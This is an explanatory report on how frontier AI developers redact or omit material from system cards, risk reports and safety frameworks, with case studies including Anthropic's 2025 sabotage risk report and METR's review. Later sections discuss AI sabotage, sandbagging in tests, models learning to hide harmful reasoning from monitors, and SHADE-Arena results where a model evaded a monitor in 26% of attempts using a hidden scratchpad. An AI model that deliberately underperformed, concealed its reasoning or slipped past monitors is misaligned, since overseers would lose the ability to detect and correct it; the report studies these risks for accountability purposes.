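# Redactions and Omissions in AI Developers' Published Safety Documents

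## What developers publish about safety, and the ways material is left out

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish documents explaining why they judge those models safe enough to use. Outsiders have few other sources on how dangerous a model might be, because the companies run many of the relevant tests themselves and hold the results. But in the published versions, developers black out some passages, replace others with vaguer wording, and leave out some material with no sign that it exists.

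Developers have legitimate reasons to leave some material out. A precise account of how a safeguard fails is also a set of instructions for getting past it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside checks of AI companies, calls this problem the transparency-security trade-off. Publishing information allows accountability and trust, while withholding it keeps it from people who would use it to do harm. But a developer could cite the same reasons to hide an embarrassing result, and a reader who has only the public text can seldom tell whether this has happened.

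### The three kinds of document

A system card describes one model or a small family of models. The developer's staff write it and normally publish it when the model is released. Some companies use the older name "model card". Strictly, a model card covers only the model and a system card also covers the software around it, but according to the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their contents overlap in practice.

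In a system card, a developer reports what a model can do, how it was tested and which safeguards were added, usually to support a decision to release it. A typical example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, finds that none reaches that level in AI self-improvement, and concludes that OpenAI's safeguards sufficiently minimize the resulting risks. Google DeepMind's model cards serve a similar purpose. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and warns that the company may update them from time to time. The current version of a card may therefore differ from the one published at launch.

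A risk report has a wider scope than a system card. It presents an argument about how much catastrophic risk a developer's models pose, considering both what the models can do and what stands in the way of harm. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first produced this way. It covers models that the company runs only internally as well as those it sells, and it describes security controls and other safeguards alongside test results. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risks from AI sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty.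 It argued from these ratings that its continued work passes a cost-benefit test for society. This is a much larger claim than the one in a system card, and it needs more evidence. Outside bodies can write risk reports too, as the nonprofit evaluator METR did with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. Developers revise their frameworks on a different schedule from their model releases. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and had replaced it eight times by July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version since May 2024. Framework commitments are conditional. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, commits the company not to release a model at its "High" capability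 level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk of severe harm. Some developers now keep a second framework for legal purposes. Anthropic published one in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) followed in May.

A developer's safety framework sets out what evidence the developer should collect, and its system cards present much of that evidence. Anthropic notes that its risk report often draws heavily on its system cards, so material missing from a card can also be missing from the report.

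### Forms of withholding

Suppose a developer's internal report contains this sentence, which is invented: "Our monitor missed 31 of 200 staged attacks, nearly all of them spread over several sessions." (A monitor is software that watches what an AI model does and raises an alarm.) The table shows seven ways the developer could keep some or all of this finding from the public.

| Form | Invented example of the public version | What a reader can still infer |
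|---|---|---|
| Marked redaction | "Our monitor missed [redacted] of 200 staged attacks, [redacted]. Reason: public safety." | That something exists, where it stood, its general subject and the reason given; its rough size, if a black bar keeps the original length |
| Removed appendix | "Appendix D [redacted]" | That an appendix exists; its subject only if the title survives, and its size only if the page numbering does |
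| Replacement text | "Our monitor missed [a number] of 200 staged attacks, [description of attack type]." | That something exists, and its subject; the reason only if the developer adds one |
| Placeholder | "We will report on the monitor's performance in a later update." | The subject, but not whether any results exist yet |
| Result given only as a summary | "The monitor caught most staged attacks." | That a test took place, and roughly how it went |
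| Separate unpublished document | "Full results are in our internal safeguards report." | That a document exists, and its subject; sometimes its outline |
| Unmarked omission | The section on monitoring ends with no mention of the test. | Nothing |

Even when a redaction is marked, readers can learn little about what was removed. Anthropic's February report lists ten controls that protect the weights, the files that make up a trained model. In a footnote to the control that requires a second employee to approve access, the company states that it removed some content for public safety. The footnote shows where the content was, what it concerned and why it was removed, but gives no idea of its length, as a black bar would. Anthropic also removed an entire appendix from the report, including its title. The next appendix starts on the same page, so the missing one could have run to half a page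 or to thirty. It stood between an appendix on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights, from which a reader could only guess at its subject.

Replacement text and placeholders are easy to confuse. With replacement text, the developer replaces specific words with a more general description, so a fuller version must exist. A placeholder is general wording, or a promise of later detail, where specific information would go. The developer may be withholding the information or may not have it yet.

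Summaries pose a different problem because they can be accurate and still leave out the important part. "The monitor caught most staged attacks" is true whether the monitor caught 169 out of 200, as in the invented case, or only 101. It also omits that the failures had something in common. OpenAI reserves the right to publish its results and safeguards in redacted or summarized form "where necessary", and in that passage it does not promise to mark where it has done so.

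Much of developers' detailed reasoning about safety is in documents they don't release to the public. OpenAI staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and planned protections into a Safeguards Report, and both go to an internal group of company leaders. OpenAI has published the required headings of a Safeguards Report, which cover the ways harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations, but outsiders can't see what it wrote under them. Google similarly requires a "safety case", an argument that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level, once a model reaches one of its critical thresholds, and an internal governance body decides whether the argument is good enough. A published framework can also be a summary of a longer document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the public summary of a separate Safety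 and Security Framework for the purposes of the European Union's code of practice.

All of these are nonpublic evidence, meaning material that a developer relies on or shows to a reviewer but does not publish. Because readers know this material exists, they can ask for it.

### Omissions without a mark

An unmarked omission is relevant material that a developer leaves out with no sign in the text that it exists. The definition is limited to relevant material because every author chooses what to include. For instance, METR's staff disclosed that they had sometimes left an unflattering claim out of their *Frontier Risk Report* because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to their core assessment, which few people would object to.

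Other omissions are harder to interpret. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper that argues for fuller system cards, reports that published cards did not mention security or safety incidents that developers had fixed in the current release, and that most described the underlying model but left out the controls around it, such as logging and rate limits. A card that lists no incidents could come from a developer that had none or from one that had several and chose not to report them, so readers end up relying on their general trust in the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) called Anthropic's August 2026 risk report a moderately positive update, presuming that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

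Readers can sometimes catch an unmarked omission by comparing a document with what the developer has promised to publish or what its competitors routinely publish. OpenAI, for example, commits in its framework to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each tracked risk area and its reasoning for major deployments, so anyone can check a system card against that list. A missing document is even easier to spot. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, critics could point to commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit, as Fortune (2025) reported. Readers usually can't detect the omission of an unexpected finding from an internal test this way, because developers usually haven't promised to publish such findings and their competitors don't routinely publish them.

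Outside reviewers can check marked redactions more easily than unmarked omissions. When a developer redacts a report, it can show a reviewer the full text, and the reviewer can then check each removal. Anthropic also commits to disclosing the existence of every redaction in the public version of a risk report. That commitment does not cover a test result that the company never wrote into the report, and a reviewer with the unredacted version could miss such a result as easily as the public could.

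### The reasons developers give

When developers explain a removal, or reserve the right to make one, they generally appeal to one of five concerns. Each has a particular harm in view:

- Misuse: someone could use the details of a dangerous capability, or of a way around a safeguard, to build a weapon or carry out an attack.
- Security of the developer's own systems: an intruder who knew exactly how the defences worked could plan around them and steal a model.
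- Commercial sensitivity: a competitor could copy training methods or other trade secrets that the developer paid to create.
- National security or legal duty: publication could give protected information to a hostile state, or put the developer in breach of export controls or a contract.
- Privacy: publication could expose individual people whose information appears in the evidence.

The companies give different reasons for leaving material out. Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and says its reasons are not limited to these. OpenAI gives intellectual property and safety as examples. Google allows for proprietary and sensitive information even when considering what to tell government authorities about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. None of these lists is clearly complete, so readers cannot rule out other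 reasons.

National security is a special case because it can prevent a developer from producing the evidence at all. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it lists nuclear risk among the areas that need more research before it can track them in the usual way. A thin passage on nuclear risk in a public document may therefore reflect work the company could not do, as well as findings it will not share.

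A removal should be judged partly by whether the stated reason fits the content. Anthropic cited public safety when it removed the detail about access controls, although the surrounding text concerns the company's defences against theft. The connection is easy to see, since a thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. But "public safety" would also cover instructions for making a toxin, and such a broad label gives readers little to test.

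The other question is whether the removed content would change a reader's view of the document's conclusions, which is known as materiality. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other. In the invented case, knowing that attacks succeed when spread over several sessions would help an attacker, so "public safety" is an accurate label. Yet if the developer had rated the risk as very low because its monitor would catch an attack, 31 misses of one predictable kind would seriously weaken that rating. Conversely, a developer might remove a customer's name and wrongly cite public safety, and the conclusion would still stand.

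Anthropic's policy includes a version of the materiality test, under which a report is "significantly redacted" when the removals leave readers of the public version unable to assess meaningfully whether they agree with its conclusions. Someone who has seen only the public version cannot easily judge this, so the test depends largely on external reviewers with access to the full text, whom Anthropic asks to assess the scope, justification, balance and materiality of its redactions. When an omission is unmarked, the developer has given no reason for reviewers to check, and they may not know that anything was left out.

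## 2023 to mid-2025: detail left out without marks

From 2023 to mid-2025, frontier developers left a good deal out of their safety documents. They seldom marked where they had removed something, and seldom gave a reason specific enough to test. None of the cases below includes a published assessment by an outsider who had seen the full text. Practice has changed since, but later rules on redaction respond to problems that these cases revealed.

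### GPT-4 and its two reasons

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data, then further trained using human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details about the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

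OpenAI listed the subjects it was withholding, so this was not strictly an unmarked omission. But a single sentence gave safety and competition as the reasons for all of them, and readers could not tell which reason applied to which subject. The two reasons call for different evidence. Withholding a detail for safety is justified if it would help someone cause harm, which a specialist in misuse could assess. Withholding it for competition is justified, at least from the company's point of view, if a rival would gain from it, and this justification weakens once rivals have worked out the same thing. A list of data sources, for example, might be valuable to competitors but useless to a terrorist. When a company gives both reasons for everything, a critic who shows that a detail is harmless has not refuted the company's position, because it can still cite competition.

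OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, soon told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe...'*, that the secrecy was primarily about competition. He told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", although he expected this to change as models became more dangerous. Someone who had read only the technical report would therefore have overestimated the role of safety. Some critics suspected a third motive, fear of copyright lawsuits. Sutskever said that OpenAI withheld its training data for much the same reason as the model's size, but did not reply when Vincent asked whether the company could rule out pirated material in the data.

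Some of the missing details were relevant to safety, though they were not safety findings themselves. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI argued that people need to know what a model learned from in order to predict where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. Other researchers had to guess at what was left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used a curve from OpenAI's paper to estimate GPT-4's size. A model of that size would have required about 28 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, while the largest dataset anyone had reported by then held 1.4 trillion.

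Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good, but she objected to a company making such decisions alone and wanted independent third parties to do more of the scrutiny. OpenAI had gone some way towards this by saying in its report that it planned to give further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing secrecy against scientific value. The report did not name these outsiders or set a date.

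OpenAI was more forthcoming in the system card attached to the same report. It described tests by more than 50 outside experts and published some unflattering results, including that the model readily re-engineered some harmful biochemical compounds described online. OpenAI also marked removals in the 2023 card, but only of a word or two at a time. In sample prompts about money laundering and unlicensed guns, it replaced the names of websites with "[redacted website]".

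### The transparency clause agreed at Seoul

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading companies promised to publish reports on their major new models. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the pledge covered tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as it was "responsible" to disclose them.

A more detailed exception followed in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The sixteen original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The seventh of the eight commitments, in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits companies to being publicly transparent about how they assess and manage severe risks. They may withhold information where publishing it would raise risk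 or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they are to give fuller details to "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

On paper, this improved on the GPT-4 report. A signatory cannot withhold information only because it is commercially sensitive, since the commercial loss has to outweigh the benefit to society. The wording is less clear about risk. It could mean that a company must also weigh added risk against the public benefit, or that any increase in risk justifies withholding information.

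The larger weakness is that the company does the weighing itself. The clause does not require it to tell anyone that it has used the exception, where it did so, or which of the two grounds it relied on. A company could leave out detail without marking the gaps and still honour the commitment in full. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, called the transparency pledge limited because of the exception. It noted that companies were still expected to inform trusted actors, but the public had no way to see whether they did.

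### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it experimental, and published no model card with it. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that safety documentation was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn reported that the documentation had still not appeared a week later.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April and was six pages long, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. It compared the model's abilities with those of five rival models using more than a dozen benchmark scores. The safety section was much less detailed. It gave five percentages from automated tests, each showing only the change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so readers could not tell how often the new model broke Google's rules. Google listed evaluations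 under its Frontier Safety Framework among its tests but gave no results for them. The main safety limitations it acknowledged were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

Google promised to publish the remaining details later, in a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available and in regular, separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said the results might be missing because Google had not finished its safety testing or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until full release. He called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

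By 9 May, Google had expanded the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to 17 pages, adding safety findings about the March model that the April card had not mentioned. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protections, and the company sets alert thresholds well below them as an early warning. The March model had crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, the level at which a model would cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more, but it had not reached the level itself. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach it, so the company was testing more often and speeding up its protections.

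It is unclear whether Google withheld the finding in April or had not yet made it. In April the company listed its framework evaluations among the tests it ran before release, which suggests that it already had the results. But in May it wrote that its tests of the earlier Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google could have reasoned this way while still testing the newer model, and the May card does not say when those tests took place. Either way, the finding mattered to a reader's view of the safety margin, though not to Google's conclusion that the model had reached none of its critical levels. Without it, someone who learned in April that the main problems were refusals and tone would have been far too reassured about the model's safety.

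Google was more open about another gap in the May card. It said it was reporting only its internal evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although outside testers had run others. The internal evaluations included no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks, which the outside testers did cover, so the public saw only multiple-choice scores on chemistry.

Google's promised technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), appeared in late June, about three months after the model's first release. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter on 29 August accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay, the "minimal" first model card and the company's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. A spokesperson replied that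 Google was honouring its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties tested its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The lawmakers had a stronger case on the purpose of the commitments than on their wording. The transparency clause sets no deadline, and Google could point out that it did eventually publish. But a safety report is meant to help outsiders judge a model while people are deciding whether and how to use it, and Google had released this model to the public weeks before publishing its first model card. The lawmakers therefore asked the company to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to publish its evaluations on a fixed timetable.

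OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released the same spring. It acknowledged the omission and said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Yet it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that outsiders could not know whether the newer model crossed any of the thresholds that GPT-4o had stayed below.

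### Stock descriptions of training data

Some omissions became so routine that readers came to expect them. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described the training data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet", along with nonpublic data from third parties, material from labelling services and contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data the company generated itself. The programmer Willison (2025), in *System Card*, called this "the expected vague description", though he otherwise enjoyed the document. Google had written of "a large-scale, diverse collection of data" in its Gemini card, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4 was no more specific. All three descriptions were general enough for the companies to reuse for their next models.

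The paragraph on Claude contains some information, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much. The index, run by a research centre at Stanford University, awards a point for each item that a developer discloses adequately. The first eighteen items concern data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, published in December 2025, gave Anthropic points for three of them: naming the ways it acquires data, identifying its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, and the notice it gives users. Anthropic scored nothing on the other fifteen, which included the main sources, the languages and subjects covered, and the size of the dataset, for which the graders would have accepted a figure rounded to one significant digit.

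Anthropic explained eleven of these eighteen answers by calling the information proprietary and citing its competitive advantages and intellectual property. This single reason is easier to argue with than the two OpenAI gave in 2023. But Anthropic repeated it in nearly the same words for the size of the dataset, the mix of languages and the purpose of each filtering step, without explaining what a competitor would gain from any of them. A more specific reason could have earned credit, since the graders would have given the point on payments for licensed data if Anthropic had stated that its contracts forbade disclosure. They gave no credit for Anthropic's description of its data cleaning as "including deduplication and classification", because "including" left unclear whether there were other steps.

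A separate index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, showed very large differences in how seven developers had documented their safety tests as of July 2025.

| Developer and model | Length of document (pages) | Pages on frontier risks | Detail on cyberattack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 122 | 36 | High |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 | 16 | Moderate |
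| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | High |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | Minimal, no figures |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 12.5 | None listed | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 | None | None |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No card found | None | None |

The comparison shows how much Meta left out, although page counts are a crude measure and the Anthropic and OpenAI documents each cover two models. Meta wrote that it had evaluated whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks and find security flaws, but it published no figures. Three competitors had published theirs, but a reader with only Meta's card might have supposed that such results are always kept secret.

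Such ratings depend entirely on what a developer has published by the time of grading. The Future of Life Institute rated Google's cyber section as highly detailed based on the 17-page card. If it had graded the section in mid-April, it would have found no cyber results to rate.

### Withheld, or not yet written

Some gaps in these documents concealed nothing, because the developers had not yet written the missing material. Early safety frameworks in particular were unfinished. Anthropic's first, from September 2023, defined its safety levels only up to the third, and the company promised to define the fourth before it trained a model that reached the third. At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in France, which implies that many such thresholds did not yet exist. Even in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute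 noted that Anthropic tracked cyber risk but had not set a formal threshold for it.

Developers sometimes disclosed these gaps. In its May 2025 model card, Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had "likely" not reached the level at which a model substantially accelerates AI research. It admitted that it had no dedicated tests for that level and had relied on the model's poor scores on a related benchmark, so readers could see that the evidence was thin and why. Google also followed up on one of the card's placeholders. It had promised a paper detailing its tests for deceptive behaviour, and by 9 May it had added a note to the card that the paper was out.

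The clearest statement of a real omission from this period concerns nuclear weapons. In the Claude 4 card, as quoted by Willison, Anthropic wrote that it does not run its own nuclear or radiological evaluations. The US National Nuclear Security Administration does the testing and, to protect sensitive information, gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic does not publish the results. Readers could tell which results were missing, who held them and why, but not whether the results supported Anthropic's view of the risk.

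## October 2025: the first redacted risk report and its outside review

On 28 October 2025, Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4 and marked where it had removed text. A review by METR accompanied the report. METR's staff had read the full version and could comment publicly on the removals. Readers of the earlier documents had no comparable information.

Anthropic called the report a pilot. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained that company policy would require such a document only for a model that passed a capability threshold that no model had yet reached. They wanted to practise writing one, find gaps in the company's safety plans, and try out internal and external review. They had never completed a case of this kind and knew of no other developer that had.

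### What Anthropic argued

Anthropic (2025) limited the report to "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Harm caused mainly by people misusing a model was outside its scope. The company concluded that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 was very low but not negligible, and it relied on three general claims:

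- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then examined nine ways sabotage could help bring about a catastrophe, such as tampering with safety experiments, planting hidden flaws in code, or copying the model's weights to an outside server. For each, it listed factors that made harm unlikely and rated them weak, moderate or strong. The overall case depended on the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and some incomplete monitoring and security. Anthropic warned that losing any one of these could raise the risk substantially, so a redaction affecting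 any of them could be important.

Anthropic left a lot of unflattering evidence in the public version. Its automated monitor for internal coding work caught only half of a set of subtle staged attacks when set to wrongly flag about 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Most employees let the coding tool change files without approving each change. Anthropic also said the danger it was least able to rule out was that the model might deliberately leak company secrets, though it thought such a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other kinds of sabotage.

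### Grounds for redaction, and the marks

Anthropic said it removed some text because publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and other text because it was commercially sensitive and would benefit the public too little to justify disclosure. The second reason closely follows the transparency clause agreed at Seoul.

This differs from Seoul in who could check the weighing. Anthropic made all the redacted text available to METR, its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and its technical employees more broadly. It asked METR and the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which wrote an internal critique of the report, to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Giving ordinary technical staff access is also a useful safeguard, since an engineer who worked on a model is well placed to notice if a company has described a redaction misleadingly.

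METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four subjects on which Anthropic redacted material: training data filtering, training methods, differences between model generations, and the state of the company's internal research. METR did not say which redaction belongs to which subject, but most are fairly easy to match from the surrounding passages.

| Passage in the public report | What a reader sees there | Probable subject |
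|---|---|---|
| Automatic filters on training data | A footnote saying that some detail was redacted | Filtering of training data |
| Steps taken to stop the model cheating on coding tasks | A remark that the version sent for review described them briefly | Training methods |
| Comparison of Opus 4 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A note that the private version has more detail, including an estimate of growth in "effective compute" | Differences between generations |
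| Comparison of Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 | A note that some details are redacted | Differences between generations |
| Reasons to doubt that Opus 4 is quietly underperforming on safety research | A note that one more weak mitigating factor was redacted | Unclear, perhaps internal research |

Some of these marks are more informative than others. The note about the mitigating factor gives both the direction and the strength of the missing evidence. If the note is accurate, the removed text would have made Anthropic's case slightly stronger, so the company was not hiding bad news there. The footnote on data filters gives neither direction nor strength. Anthropic says in the main text that the filters cover much but not all of the training data, and the missing detail could make that sound better or worse.

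Readers can't tell from any of the five marks which of the two grounds applied. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had the same weakness, but for the October 2025 report, someone outside the company had seen the details.

### The four criteria

METR's official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft with the proposed redactions and replacement text. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel and comment publicly on the redactions as long as it revealed nothing confidential.

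METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions, so it could check whether they differed only where redactions were marked in the public version. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, and stated this publicly to give readers some assurance that the redactions did not affect other parts of the text.

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four criteria, which the company has since written into its policy for external reviewers.

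**Scope** is the general nature and extent of what was removed. METR described the redactions as relatively small and named their four subjects. This is modest information, but the public could not have learned it from the redaction marks, which don't show how much text was removed.

**Justification** is whether the reviewer agrees with the company's public reasons for the redactions. METR agreed that all the removed information fell under misuse or commercial sensitivity, but its explanation was mainly about competition. It said the full text would have disclosed more about how Anthropic developed and used its recent models, which would plausibly benefit rivals. METR did not say which redactions, if any, were needed to prevent misuse, so readers cannot tell which reason applies to which passage.

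The **balancing test** weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. METR found the balance reasonable. Its impression was that disclosure would in each case have had a "marginal or negative" benefit for transparency or safety. METR did not give separate reasoning for each removal, which would have been hard to do without describing what it had promised to keep confidential.

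Anthropic asked METR whether any redaction was material to METR's substantive disagreements with the report. That is narrower than the question most readers would want answered, because a reviewer might agree with a company only on the basis of redacted evidence. No redaction would then be material to a disagreement, but readers without the evidence would have no way to reach the same view. METR went beyond the question and named two redactions that were material to its overall assessment: the estimate of growth in effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

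METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance, so it considered two of them both material and appropriate. That position is coherent, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement on those points.

### One redaction in full: the growth in effective compute

Effective compute measures progress in training from both better methods and more hardware. METR defines it as an estimate of how much computation would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. In a hypothetical case, if a developer uses three times as much computation for its new model as for its last one, and improved methods make each unit of computation twice as productive, its effective compute grows sixfold.

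The figure mattered for the first of Anthropic's three claims, that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks. Test results supported the claim, but a model could in theory do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More tests of the same kind cannot fully rule this out, since a model that hid its abilities in one test could hide them in the next.

Part of Anthropic's answer was an argument from continuity. Sonnet 3.7 was very widely used and had consistent problems with reliability. If Opus 4 was only pretending to have similar problems, Anthropic's models must have quickly gone from being genuinely unreliable to being reliable, able to fake unreliability and inclined to do so. This is hard to believe if Opus 4 was a modest step up from Sonnet 3.7, but easier to believe if effective compute increased enormously. The argument therefore depends on the size of the increase, which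 Anthropic redacted.

METR recommended that Anthropic publish a summary of the redacted information it had used to rule out dramatic capability differences between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In the final version, Anthropic states that Opus 4 differs from Sonnet 3.7 "to a moderate degree in several ways", but that the differences are small enough to rule out dramatic changes in capabilities or reasoning style. It also states that the reviewed version included a coarse estimate of the growth in effective compute.

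From this wording, readers learn that an estimate exists, what it measures, who has seen it and what Anthropic concluded from it, but not the number, a range for it or how Anthropic worked it out. METR accepted the wording and thought it right to redact the estimate. The commercial reason is easy to understand, because a competitor who knew the figure and could guess at Anthropic's hardware could work out how quickly the company's training methods were improving.

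Readers have one clue from elsewhere in the public text, where Anthropic lists changes that would cast doubt on whether the report still applied to a later model. One such change is pretraining gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute over the previous model the report covers. So readers know roughly how large a jump the company would find worrying, but not whether the step from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 was smaller. If it was, Anthropic could have said so, which would have made the argument much easier to assess and probably told competitors little.

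METR's check on the estimate was limited. Anthropic at first shared little about its method. It later explained how it had estimated its compute multipliers, which represent gains in efficiency, and shared details on whether Opus 4's final score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software problems, was consistent with a forecast from early in the model's reinforcement learning. This comparison is directly relevant to sandbagging because a model that began to hold back partway through training should fall below its earlier trend. But METR was "not able to directly verify the accuracy" of the estimates, so it could judge only whether Anthropic's figure, if correct, would support the claim.

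METR did have some evidence of its own. It had separately measured the length of software tasks that Opus 4 could complete, and the results informed its view that the model had limited abilities. As with any other test, though, sandbagging could have affected the results.

### The assurance checklist

Comparing two versions of a report cannot reveal what a company's staff left out of both, or any honest mistakes they made. METR tried to address some of these gaps with an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that its assessment depended on and only the developer could confirm. It had first used one with OpenAI, when it evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

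METR gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked whether the company could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. Some were about training, for example that nothing had been done to silently reduce a capability relevant to Anthropic's danger thresholds. Others were about the model's conduct, including that nobody had seen it deliberately perform poorly in tests at any point in training. Several were about METR's access, for example that it could get results from the model comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally.

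The broadest assumption was that Anthropic had withheld no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. Asking a developer to confirm this comes close to asking it to vouch that there are no unmarked omissions. A company can leave something out without making a false statement, but if it has confirmed this assumption in writing, its employees may know that the confirmation is untrue. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers.

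METR published the questions without Anthropic's answers and did not say whether the company had confirmed each assumption. The list is still somewhat useful to the public because it shows which facts METR thought the argument relied on, and anyone can put the same questions to another developer.

### The answer that changed

One of the answers became partly public because it was wrong. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it responds, which Anthropic calls extended thinking, and the company's monitors check this text for signs of bad intentions. METR wanted to know whether training had rewarded or penalised what the model wrote there. If a developer penalises a model for alarming content in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing such content while still acting on it. Monitors would then detect fewer and fewer warning signs, and their reports would look increasingly reassuring.

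Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff investigated further and found evidence that it may not have been, so the company revised parts of the report. In the published version, Anthropic says that training applied some pressure that "likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their extended thinking. It blames "internal miscommunications" that became clear only through METR's questions, and says the work with METR sped up some changes in its practices.

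The correction is relevant to the second of Anthropic's three claims, that Opus 4 cannot reliably hide what it is doing on complex tasks. Part of the evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful task alongside an innocent one without making a monitor suspicious. When the monitor could read its extended thinking, Opus 4 never succeeded, because it kept mentioning the harmful task there despite clear instructions not to. When Anthropic turned extended thinking off and gave the model a hidden scratchpad, it succeeded in 26% of attempts. The zero success rate therefore depends on the model mentioning the harmful task in its reasoning, which is the habit that training pressure could weaken.

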